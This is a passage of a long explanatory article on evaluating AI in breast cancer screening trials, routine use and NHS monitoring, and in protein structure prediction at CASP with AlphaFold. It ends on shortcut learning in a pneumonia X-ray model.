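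Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Barcelona breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience. The trial also collected no data on race or ethnicity.

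### Trials under way

A British trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is set to be several times larger. The NHS will invite nearly 700,000 women (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The trial began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, with £10 million of public funding and plans for 30 sites (张, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua, 2026).

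The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives the design. Each screening centre uses one AI product, which the researchers choose at random from those approved for the trial. They then randomly assign whole clinic days, so that all the women who attend on a given day have their mammograms read in the same way:

- **Standard reading:** two human experts read each mammogram.
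- **AI as second reader:** one human expert reads the mammogram, then the AI looks for cancers the expert may have missed.
- **AI first:** the AI estimates the risk. One expert reads low-risk mammograms and two read high-risk ones, knowing the AI's result. Those with a very high score always go to arbitration.

Humans make the final decision in all three groups. When the AI cannot read a woman's mammogram, for instance because she has breast implants, two humans read it, but she still counts in her randomly assigned group. The comparison therefore covers the whole service, including mammograms the AI cannot read.

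The EDITH researchers will test whether each AI method finds more cancers than standard reading, and regard one more per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain. They will also test whether AI leads to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000 women. This limit is strict, because the recall rate in MASAI's interim analysis, which Sánchez summarises, was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, a difference of about two per 1,000.

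EDITH's first analysis will come before the interval cancers are known. The final analysis requires a second round of screening or more than three years of follow-up, and because enrolment is planned until November 2028, it is unlikely before the end of 2031. EDITH might then be just large enough to answer the question that MASAI left open. At the interval cancer rate in the retrospective NHS study, a group of about 220,000 women, the size of each group in EDITH, would have roughly 640 interval cancers under standard reading. If AI reduced that number by 12%, the confidence interval would run from about a 1% to about a 21% reduction, or slightly wider because the researchers randomise days instead of individual women.

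Near the end of the EDITH trial, researchers will also compare the participating companies' AI programs by running them on the same stored mammograms to see which works best with each make of machine. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the start of recruitment but warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

For pancreatic cancer, the next step is AI-PACED, a trial in which REDMOD analyses a series of CT scans from people at higher risk. Mayo Clinic says the trial will measure cancer detection, false alarms and clinical outcomes. It describes the trial as prospective but does not mention randomisation. As of June 2026, it had reported no results.

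A comparison group would be very important because a patient who learns of the disease 16 months earlier, about REDMOD's median lead, but dies on the same day they would have otherwise, appears to survive 16 months longer. Researchers can avoid this error, known as lead-time bias, by randomly assigning people to scanning with or without the program and comparing deaths from the date of assignment. Repeated scans may not resolve many false alarms. The program's results agreed between scans of the same patient 90% to 92% of the time, so if it flags a healthy person once, it may well do so again.

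### Routine use in Germany

Randomised trials are slow and usually test one fixed way of using a program. Records of routine use can cover more hospitals and show how doctors use a program when they are free to choose. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, the largest such study of mammography. PRAIM included 461,818 women, 119 radiologists, 12 screening sites and machines from five manufacturers. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

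Two radiologists read every mammogram, whether or not they used AI. Vara's software tagged over half of the mammograms as normal before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read these without help, and if they judged one clear, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider.

The radiologists decided for each mammogram whether to use the AI software. A mammogram counted in the AI group if at least one reader had used the software, which gave 260,739 women in the AI group and 201,079 in the control group. But radiologists could see the normal tags in their worklists before choosing. Some read the tagged mammograms quickly in the AI software, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because it could enlarge all four images at once, which helps with difficult cases.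 The AI group therefore had a larger share of women who were obviously healthy, with 59.4% tagged normal compared with 53.3% of the control group.

The team had not expected this and had to change its analysis. For each mammogram, they estimated the chance that a radiologist would use AI, based on who read it and whether it was tagged normal. They then gave the most weight to mammograms that could easily have ended up in either group, which changed the results considerably.

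| Measure | AI, raw | No AI, raw | AI, weighted | No AI, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In the raw figures, the AI group had about 8% more detected cancers and 16% more recalls. After weighting, it had 17.6% more detected cancers (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and slightly fewer recalls. The raw and weighted figures may differ partly because the radiologists who used AI most often also recalled more women in general. Weighting is a reasonable way to deal with such differences, but the favourable result on recalls depends entirely on it.

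Eisemann and colleagues tested the correction by also adjusting for age, breast density and screening round, which did not change the detection result. They then repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found almost no effect, as expected. However, the weighting accounted for the normal tag but not the safety net. Among mammograms without the tag, the software rated 3.7% as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group. If this gap remained after the weighting, it could explain part of the AI group's higher detection rate.

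The safety net's records provide an unweighted check on the estimate of one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of these women had cancer, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway, but the count is close to the weighted estimate. Together with MASAI's randomised result, it makes a real increase in detection likely.

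The benefit to patients is less clear than in MASAI. About 60% of the extra cancers (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, a non-invasive form that is especially prone to overdiagnosis. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, which could have been due to chance. The minimum follow-up was only 200 days, so the team could not yet count interval cancers.

The normal tag may also have made some radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the software considered normal. In the control group, they found 25 among 107,164, nearly twice the rate. An average improvement can hide this kind of loss, but the evidence for it here is only borderline because there were so few cancers, and the two groups had partly different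 readers.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged mammograms. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls and less than half the reading. The calculation leaves out any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

### A live test in the NHS

A program can also run on current patients without affecting their care. After their retrospective study, Kelly and colleagues did this at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024. The program read mammograms from 9,266 women, typically within 18 minutes, while the first human reader began reading them after two days.

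The team had set the program's thresholds using the two services' mammograms from about 2016. After roughly two weeks, the program was flagging far more women than expected, so the team raised the thresholds, aiming for it to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did.

| Service and threshold | Flagged by the program | Flagged by the first reader |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original | 11.3% | 3.8% |
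| Service 1, adjusted | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, original | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, adjusted | 10% | 4.7% |

The adjustment brought the first service to the target, but the second was still more than five points above the human reader.

The program still ranked mammograms well. Its AUC was 0.98 for each breast, the same as in the retrospective study when the team counted cancers in the same way. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but many more women score above a fixed threshold. A program can therefore match its high published AUC and still produce more false alarms than a clinic can handle.

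This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to set up a model and the data it later receives. Kelly and colleagues suggest several causes. The services had newer machines, and human readers had become more selective, which widened the gap. The share of women with cancer also varied, and was higher after the adjustment. The team thinks that new thresholds can handle moderate shifts, but that a large change in the images may require retraining.

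Recalibration also raises the problem of the reference standard again. The team had to act within weeks, long before interval or next-round cancers could be known, so it matched the program's recall rate to the first reader's. The recall rate does not show whether a program flags more women because it detects more early tumours or because of a new machine. The AUC does not distinguish the two either, since it was based on 73 cancers found at screening, all in women whom human readers had recalled.

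### Monitoring and updates after approval

Small numbers make continuous monitoring difficult. In the London test, results swung from week to week, and two months of data were too few to tell whether the program worked equally well for different groups of women. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points takes 10,000 to 15,000 mammograms from each group. Women of mixed ethnicity made up about 1% of their retrospective study. At that share, a service that screens 30,000 women a year would need more than 30 years to collect enough mammograms from them. About 2.1 million women have breast screening in the UK each year, according to 张, so a national system could collect enough in about six months.

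The programs also change. During PRAIM, Vara updated its software ten times and its AI models three times. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Under MASAI's rules, the share of these cancers read by only one radiologist would halve. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the share with the top score barely changed (44.5% against 45.0%).

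Repeating a trial of 100,000 women for every update would be impractical. Kelly and colleagues point to predetermined change control plans as part of the answer. In such a plan, a manufacturer states which changes it intends to make to a model and how it will test them. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise the plan along with the product, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The plan's value depends on the reference used in its tests. If the manufacturer tests updates only against cancers found at screening, an update could pass even if it makes the model worse at finding cancers that radiologists miss.

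The NHS screening programme still requires two human readers, and at the time of the London test its software could not automatically record an AI's result. One of EDITH's aims is to develop a way to monitor AI nationwide, according to the ISRCTN registry. The NHS will change its screening process only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as current practice, Zhang reports.

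## Checking protein structures against blind experiments

Researchers may wait years to learn whether an AI program read a mammogram correctly. They can often check a predicted protein structure within months, because a laboratory can measure the protein's shape and compare it with the prediction atom by atom. The scientists who make these measurements have the role that annotators have in radiology. Their evidence is usually much stronger than an expert's opinion of an image, but they make mistakes too. Since 2020, predictions have been good enough that when a prediction and a measurement disagree, the laboratory may have made the error.

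### How laboratories measure a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists call residues once they are linked. The backbone runs the length of the chain, and a side chain sticks out from each residue. Biologists measure the distances between atoms in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre. Two bonded carbon atoms are typically about 1.5 Å apart.

In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal from many copies of the protein, fire X-rays at it and record the pattern of spots that the scattered rays make. To reconstruct an image, they need the brightness of each spot and the phase of the wave that made it, meaning where its peaks and troughs fall. The detector records the brightness but not the phase. Researchers recover the phases with further experiments or estimate them from a model of a similar protein. They then calculate an electron density map, a three-dimensional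 picture of where the electrons are, and build a chain of atoms that fits inside it.

In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers freeze the protein in a thin layer of ice, photograph many thousands of copies with an electron microscope and combine the pictures into a density map. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) works on proteins in solution. A strong magnet and radio pulses produce signals that show, among other things, which atoms are close together, and a computer searches for shapes that fit these signals. Researchers usually publish a set of these shapes, called an ensemble.

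A published protein structure is an interpretation of experimental data. Loops and side chains often move, which blurs the density map, so researchers have to judge where to place those atoms. Laboratories deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, often with the underlying measurements. Other researchers can use those measurements to check a disputed detail instead of asking more experts for their opinion.

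### How CASP works

CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested prediction methods every two years since 1994. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, describe the procedure:

1. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures that they are about to solve, or have solved but not made public.
2. The organisers release only the amino acid sequences.
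3. Entrants submit their predictions, up to five for each target. Automatic servers have 72 hours and other entrants typically have three weeks.
4. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures.
5. The organisers publish all the predictions and the analyses.

Assessors cannot compete in the parts of the experiment they judge, according to CASP (2026). Entrants cannot tune a program to the test because they do not have the answers. The organisers publish every prediction, so nobody can leave out the failures.

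CASP still has a form of verification bias, because it can only score proteins whose structures a laboratory has solved. Some proteins, and parts of many others, have no fixed shape and leave no clear trace in a density map, so the assessors have nothing to compare a prediction with.

The main score for single proteins is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the prediction over the experimental structure and measures how far each residue's central carbon atom is from its experimental position. If P1 is the percentage of residues within 1 Å, P2 the percentage within 2 Å, and so on, then

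GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4.

Suppose a protein has 200 residues, of which the model places 140 within 1 Å of their experimental positions, 170 within 2 Å, 190 within 4 Å and all 200 within 8 Å. The percentages are 70, 85, 95 and 100, so the score is their average, 87.5. The program looks for the best overlay separately for each distance, so one badly placed loop does not lower the score for the rest of the protein.

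A GDT_TS score above about 50 usually means the overall fold is correct. At the top of the scale, the score is too coarse to detect small errors. A prediction with every residue 0.9 Å out of place would score 100. GDT_TS also ignores side chains, although they often determine what a protein binds to.

### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

In 2020, 97 research groups took part in CASP14. DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2, a neural network that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence and the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins. Residues that touch tend to change together during evolution, so the related sequences contain clues about the shape.

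*Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median GDT_TS of 92.4. The best of AlphaFold 2's five predictions scored above 90 on 58 of 92 domains (sections of a protein that the assessors scored separately) and above 70 on 87. The mean score of its first-choice predictions was lower, at 88.0, because a few were poor. The system produced almost all the predictions automatically, but the team intervened in a handful, for instance to stop a very long protein from coming out partly unfolded.

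Other groups did better on only four targets. Two years earlier, the best predictions for the hardest proteins had scored a little above 60.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise CASP, treat a score above 90 as competitive with experiment. They chose 90 because the best scores for the easiest proteins were about that high in earlier rounds, and they took this to be roughly the limit that experimental error allowed. But in CASP14 the best scores for such proteins averaged about 95, so 90 cannot have been the limit. A better way to find the limit is to measure the same protein twice and see how closely the two experiments agree, as crystallographers later did.

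### Was the prediction or the experiment wrong?

In earlier rounds, when a prediction disagreed with an experiment, the organisers could nearly always conclude that the prediction was wrong. After CASP14 they had to look at each case more carefully. For each of the three lowest-scoring targets, they found an explanation other than a simple failure of the program.

Two of these targets were NMR structures. One was a protein that moves a great deal, and the best predictions may have matched one of the shapes it adopts. For the other, the best predictions agreed better than the published structure did with the NMR measurements of which atoms were close together. The remaining target was one of the 52 protein subunits that form the tail, or flagellum, of a bacterium. Part of each subunit tucks into its neighbour, but the entrants had to predict the subunit alone because they had not been given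 details of how the subunits fit together.

Crystals can also distort a protein where neighbouring copies press against it. Daniel Rigden, one of the assessors, examined seven targets in which small regions of the best predictions differed from the crystal structure. Of the 105 residues in those regions, 64 (61%) were close to a neighbouring copy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude that the predictions for those regions were probably closer to the protein's natural shape. The 61% is well above chance, since only 23% of residues touched a neighbour in a later set of crystal structures. But crystal contacts are on the surface, where flexible loops are also harder to predict, so some of the 64 may be prediction errors.

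Poor data may explain more of the disagreement. Average scores were lower for blurrier X-ray structures and lowest for cryo-EM. However, the proteins with the poorest data also tended to have the fewest known relatives, which should make them harder to predict. The organisers could not separate the two effects.

In one case, a prediction exposed a definite mistake and helped to correct it. The laboratory had misaligned part of the sequence with its map. The correction depended on which of two prolines, a type of amino acid, had a bend that occurs in only about one proline in 15.

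As in the Chinese retinal study, reviewing disagreements cannot reveal errors that both sides share. AlphaFold was trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, so it could have learned mistakes that laboratories commonly make.

### Going back to the measurements

Crystallographers can judge a prediction and a published structure against the same density map. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023), Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues did this for 102 recently solved crystal structures. They calculated new maps without using the published structures, so the maps could not be biased towards those structures. But they started from AlphaFold's predictions to estimate the missing phases, so any remaining bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

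Even so, the published structures matched the maps much better, with an average correlation of 0.86 compared with 0.56 for the predictions. On a scale where the whole map's average density is 0 and typical variation is 1, the density in one protein averaged 2.8 where the published structure placed a particular side chain. It averaged 0.1, or essentially nothing, where AlphaFold placed that side chain.

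The published structures had an advantage because researchers had fitted them to data from the same crystals. For a fairer comparison, Terwilliger and colleagues took 926 pairs of structures, each pair showing one protein crystallised in two different ways. The table shows how far a prediction typically is from a crystal structure, and how far apart two crystal structures of the same protein typically are.

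| Difference from a crystal structure | AlphaFold | Same protein, different crystal form |
|---|---|---|
| Typical backbone distance (median) | 1.0 Å | 0.6 Å |
| The same, after removing large-scale bending | 0.4 Å | 0.4 Å |
| Side chains in a different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains that clearly contradict the data | 7% | 2% |

The side-chain figures leave out residues at crystal contacts and those about which AlphaFold had low confidence.

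Over short distances, AlphaFold's backbone matched the crystal structure as closely as another experiment would have. The additional error over longer distances came from gradual bending along the protein and from whole domains at slightly wrong angles. Its side chains were wrong much more often than differences between crystals could explain, and this was also true of the side chains that matter to the protein's function. Of the 733 residues that the laboratories had singled out in their papers, AlphaFold's predictions for 53 (7%) contradicted the data.

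The predictions, though, looked slightly better than the published structures by the usual checks of chemical plausibility. Only 0.2% of side chains in the predictions had unusual shapes, compared with 1.5% in the published structures. An expert who judged by appearance alone could therefore have preferred the less accurate structure.

Terwilliger and colleagues chose proteins whose structures were hard to solve, but AlphaFold gave 86% of their residues its highest confidence rating, compared with 36% of residues across all human proteins. They tested AlphaFold 2, and AlphaFold 3 has since improved on it modestly.

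### Solving crystals with predictions

Crystallographers can also test a prediction by using it to recover the phases of an X-ray experiment, a technique called molecular replacement. They place the predicted model in the crystal, calculate the phases it would produce and combine them with the measured brightness of the spots. If the model is close to the real structure, the resulting map becomes clearer and shows features that the model lacked, whereas a badly wrong model produces mostly noise. For the method to work, the model's backbone usually has to be within about 1.5 Å of the real one.

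Terwilliger's group tried this on 215 crystal structures, from which the 102 above also came. The original laboratories had determined the phases by experiment, probably because molecular replacement with older models had failed. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review by Google DeepMind staff (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), reports that molecular replacement with AlphaFold's predictions worked for 208 of the 215. Automated rebuilding then placed at least half of the backbone positions within 2 Å of the published ones in 87% of cases. This is strong evidence that the predicted folds were right. It does not contradict the less favorable comparison with the maps, because molecular replacement tolerates errors in side chains and loops.

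CASP14 had already provided a few cases in which nobody yet knew the structure. Three laboratories had crystal data that they could not turn into structures until they used the entrants' predictions. A fourth structure came from combining a prediction with a blurry cryo-EM map.

### Comparisons in solution and in cells

AlphaFold's predictions compare more favorably with structures determined by NMR than with those determined by crystallography. Fowler and Williamson, in a study that Kovalevskiy and colleagues review, checked AlphaFold's predictions and the published NMR structures of 904 human proteins against the NMR data. AlphaFold's prediction fitted the data significantly better for 30% of the proteins and the published structure did for 2%, with no clear difference for the rest. AlphaFold seems to do better partly because it more accurately places hydrogen bonds, which are weak links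 that help hold a protein in shape.

Some of these 904 proteins may resemble ones that DeepMind used to train AlphaFold. Another study avoided this problem by testing nine small proteins that were not in the training data. The predictions fitted the NMR measurements almost as well as the experimental structures did, and sometimes better. The results were more mixed for short protein fragments.

Whether AlphaFold is more accurate than an experiment depends on the experiment. NMR gives relatively sparse information about atom positions, and AlphaFold can fill the gaps with what it learned from thousands of crystal structures. A high-resolution X-ray map shows where nearly every atom is, so AlphaFold has few gaps to fill.

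Unlike the other two methods, chemical cross-linking can measure proteins inside living cells. Researchers add a molecule that links amino acids that are close together, then break up the proteins and identify the linked pieces. In human cells, 92% of the links within a protein were compatible with high-confidence AlphaFold predictions for proteins that had no experimental structure. For experimental structures, the figure was between 89% and 99%. A link shows only that two amino acids are within a certain distance of each other, so it can detect a misplaced domain but not a misplaced side chain.

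### The plateau in single-protein scores

In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2026), Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues review CASP16, held in 2024. The best scores for single proteins improved slightly from 2020 to 2022 and hardly at all from 2022 to 2024, despite the release of AlphaFold 3. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, at least one entrant found the right fold for every target.

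The organisers think scores have stopped rising because, for most proteins, predictions now differ from the experimental structures by no more than the experimental error. Consistent with this, entrants produced fewer poor predictions than before but did not improve on their best ones, as one would expect if those were already within that error.

But most of the successful entrants built their methods around some version of AlphaFold, so they could also have stopped improving at the same point because they share its errors. Lower scores were most clearly associated with larger proteins. Of the 21 cases in which the best score was below 90, only three came from proteins of fewer than 500 residues. Large proteins might be harder to predict, harder to measure, or both. The comparison between crystal forms also suggests that AlphaFold 2 could still be improved, at least in side chains and the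 angles between domains, which GDT_TS measures poorly or not at all.

CASP16 measured the experimental limit directly for one unusual target, the water and ions around an RNA molecule. Two cryo-EM studies had mapped them independently, and the agreement between the two maps showed how well a perfect prediction could score. The submissions scored well below that. Independently repeating the experiments for a sample of single proteins would test the organisers' explanation for the plateau.

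The CASP16 predictions were again good enough to help the laboratories. The cryo-EM assessor compared both the predictions and the experimental structures with the maps, and suggested improvements to three of the experimental structures. Outside CASP, automated checks have found at least one published cryo-EM structure in which the sequence appears to be shifted along the chain, so that residues are in their neighbours' places. A version rebuilt using AlphaFold fitted the map well.

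A prediction has helped researchers identify a protein they did not know was there. While solving the structure of a transport system from a mycobacterium, they found an extra component in their map and traced its backbone. They searched AlphaFold's database for a matching shape and found a candidate called LucB. They confirmed in the laboratory that LucB stays attached when the rest of the system is purified.

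These uses make future experimental structures less independent of the programs they test. Kovalevskiy and colleagues found that by January 2023, about 850 entries in the Protein Data Bank were associated with papers that used AlphaFold. Researchers can correct a wrong prediction where the experimental map is clear, but they may leave the predicted atoms in place where it is blurred. A later comparison would then count any error in those atoms as agreement. CASP's secrecy does not prevent this, because it keeps the experimental structure from the entrants but does not stop the laboratory from running AlphaFold.

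### Where predictions still failed in 2024

In CASP16, predictions had much larger errors for targets other than single proteins. For complexes of several proteins, the best predictions had a median score of about 0.8 out of 1 for identifying which residues touch between proteins. That was far better than in 2020, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues believe experiments are more accurate.

Antibodies bound to their targets were especially difficult to predict. Two proteins that have interacted for millions of years have matching changes in their sequences, but an antibody develops within one person or animal, so AlphaFold has no such changes to use. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that the most successful group predicted more than 60% of these complexes correctly. The group generated many candidate positions with a traditional method that calculates how two surfaces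 fit together, then refined them with AlphaFold. There were only eight targets, so the result could easily change in the next round.

For RNA, a molecule related to DNA that can also fold into complex shapes, neural networks did no better than traditional methods on the 42 targets. Both did badly unless the structure of a related molecule was already known. The predictions usually included the standard base pairs that form RNA's double helices, but missed most of the irregular pairs that help determine the overall shape. In one example, the best prediction had none of the six irregular pairs that the experiment found. The likely reason is a lack of training data, since the Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. In *RNA Puzzles*, a 2026 talk about a similar series of blind tests, Miao warns that structures in a program's training data can leak into the test, and proposes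 scoring familiar and unfamiliar targets separately.

Drug developers need to know how small molecules, called ligands, attach to proteins. AlphaFold 3 outperformed every entrant at predicting this, with a median error just over 1 Å. Researchers usually count anything within 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist choosing which compound to make next would need about 1 Å. Roughly half of the predictions met that standard. The test was also fairly easy, because 189 of the 228 complexes that two drug companies supplied involved the same protein, and the archive already contained similar compounds for many of them.

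Entrants were much worse at predicting how strongly each ligand binds. Their rankings put about 71% of pairs of ligands in the right order (a Kendall's tau of 0.42), compared with 50% for guessing. They did no better when the organisers gave them the experimental structures, so errors in the predicted structures were not the main obstacle.

Predictions are difficult to test when a protein switches between several shapes. In CASP14, one target was a transporter that opens first to one side of a cell membrane and then to the other. The entrants could not tell from the sequence which state the laboratory had captured, so the AlphaFold team submitted both among its five predictions. In CASP16, entrants had at least partial success on five of ten targets with several shapes, but accurately predicted a previously unknown shape for only one target. The assessors note that some of the predictions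 that appeared to fail may show real shapes that no experiment has captured yet.

### CASP17

The organisers responded by choosing harder targets for CASP17, which ran in 2026. The listed targets include antibody and other immune complexes, ligands, RNA and DNA, and proteins with several shapes. CASP kept single proteins and ordinary complexes mainly when they were hard to predict, for instance because they were very large, sat in a cell membrane or had few known relatives. For complexes, entrants first had to predict how many copies of each protein there were, and received the answer only in a second stage.

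For some of the proteins with several shapes, the assessors planned to compare predictions directly with experimental measurements instead of a published structure. No single structure describes such a protein, but an experiment can still measure, for example, the average distance between two parts of it. The assessors calculate the measurements each predicted set of shapes would produce and compare them with the real ones. This removes one layer of interpretation, although very different sets of shapes can produce the same average.

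In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua on the results CASP presented in Rome. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins, immune complexes and complexes overall. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best candidate.

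Their article, based on information from the supercomputer centre, gives only ranks. The team came first for immune complexes, but that doesn't show how many complexes it got right or whether predictions have come closer to experimental results since 2024. The scores themselves will be hard to compare with those from earlier rounds, because the organisers deliberately chose more difficult targets.

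### Confidence scores

Most users of AlphaFold have no experimental structure to compare its prediction with, so they rely on the program's own estimate of its accuracy. For each residue, AlphaFold 2 outputs a confidence score from 0 to 100 called pLDDT. DeepMind trained pLDDT to predict another score, lDDT, which measures how well the distances between nearby atoms in the predicted structure match those in the experimental structure.

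Researchers can check the confidence score whenever a new structure appears. In CASP14, AlphaFold 2's estimates of its own errors scored 0.91 out of 1. The estimates were less accurate for some of the targets whose experimental structures were in doubt, so Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between estimated and measured errors might help identify unreliable experiments.

Terwilliger and colleagues measured how far residues at each level of confidence were from their positions in crystal structures:

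| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Share more than 2 Å off |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| For comparison: same protein, different crystal form | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The pLDDT score clearly separates better predictions from worse ones, but one in ten of the most confident positions was still badly wrong, partly because the score covers only a residue's immediate surroundings. If a whole domain is in the wrong place, every residue in it can be correctly positioned relative to its neighbours and still be far from where it should be. AlphaFold estimates errors in the relative positions of distant parts separately, as predicted aligned error. Neither estimate can account for a ligand or a change in conditions that is not included in the program's input.

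During CASP14, Jumper and colleagues used low confidence scores to find failed predictions before they had seen the experimental structures. AlphaFold's first prediction for one section of a very large protein had a confidence of 37.5. The team gave it better information about related sequences, and the confidence rose to 79.7. Comparison with the experimental structure later showed that accuracy (GDT_TS) had risen from 16.6 to 76.2. But for another section of the same protein, the same change raised confidence from 75.0 to 89.3 while accuracy fell slightly, from 79.2 to 78.9.

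Choosing the prediction with the highest confidence can mean picking an overconfident one over a more accurate one. The AlphaFold team worried about this when it used an experimental version of the system on a coronavirus protein, because that version's training could have inflated its confidence scores. Before choosing, the team checked on five other viral proteins that higher confidence still went with higher accuracy. The choice seems to have worked, since AlphaFold reached a GDT_TS of 87 on the coronavirus protein.

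Outside estimates of accuracy have done worse, especially when one program was far better than the rest. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, CASP's community predicted the structures of ten coronavirus proteins and used many methods to estimate which predictions were best. When laboratories later solved two of the structures, AlphaFold's predictions were by far the most accurate. Only one estimation method had ranked an AlphaFold prediction first, and it did so for only one of the two proteins. Many of these methods give higher scores to predictions that resemble the others, so AlphaFold probably scored lower because its predictions differed from those of less accurate programs. A panel of experts could fail in the same way when judging a model that detects more than its members do.

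AlphaFold's estimates of its own accuracy also did better than independent estimates in CASP16. Entrants had to pick the best of about 8,000 predictions for each protein. Those who used AlphaFold 2's confidence typically chose a prediction 0.02 worse than the best available on lDDT's scale of 0 to 1, compared with about 0.05 for the best independent methods. CASP17 therefore stopped testing independent estimates for single proteins. A system that can predict structures cannot necessarily judge its own predictions. Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that general-purpose coding agents were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

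Confidence scores are harder to interpret for complexes. In a bacterial study that Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe, predictions with an interface score above 0.85 rarely contradicted the chemical links found in cells, while those between 0.55 and 0.85 ranged from good to poor. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026) convert such scores into probabilities in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*. They use known structures to estimate how often predictions with a given score reach a set level of quality, assuming that a higher score never means a lower chance of success. A biologist can then read a score as, for example, a 70% chance that the predicted interface is good enough. That probability is reliable only if the new complex resembles those used for calibration. Antibody complexes, for which a warning would be most useful, may differ from the rest.

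## Tests of whether a model is right for the wrong reason

A predicted protein structure gives the positions of thousands of atoms, and a program is very unlikely to get most of them right without having learned something about how proteins fold. A model that reads X-rays often outputs a single number, which is much easier to get right for a bad reason. If one hospital treats far more pneumonia than another, a network can score well by recognising which hospital took the X-ray. The hospital is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in that dataset but has nothing to do with the condition itself.

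Radiologists can check a model's flags themselves when the model is designed to find things they can see. The further a model surpasses experts, the more of its correct answers they cannot check by looking. REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer program, flags scans that look normal to radiologists, so they cannot tell from the image whether a flag reflects an early cancer or only the patient's age. Later diagnoses can show that the flags predict cancer, but not what in the scans they are based on.

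### Recognising the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept 3,807 X-rays from Indiana for testing. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH X-rays, partly because the Mount Sinai labels included cases in which a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

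| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH together, ranked only by hospital | 0.861 |

The AUC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs in the combined test, the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the patient without it came from NIH. A network can rank those pairs correctly by identifying which hospital each image came from, without using any information from the lungs.

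Recognising the hospital was easy. A network trained to do so was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It made use of a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but covering the token would not have been enough. On a typical NIH X-ray, 36 of 49 regions each identified the hospital with at least 95% confidence. (A region's result also draws on its surroundings, so the signal may be less widespread than this suggests.)

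Zech and colleagues tested whether the pneumonia network used this information by building five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
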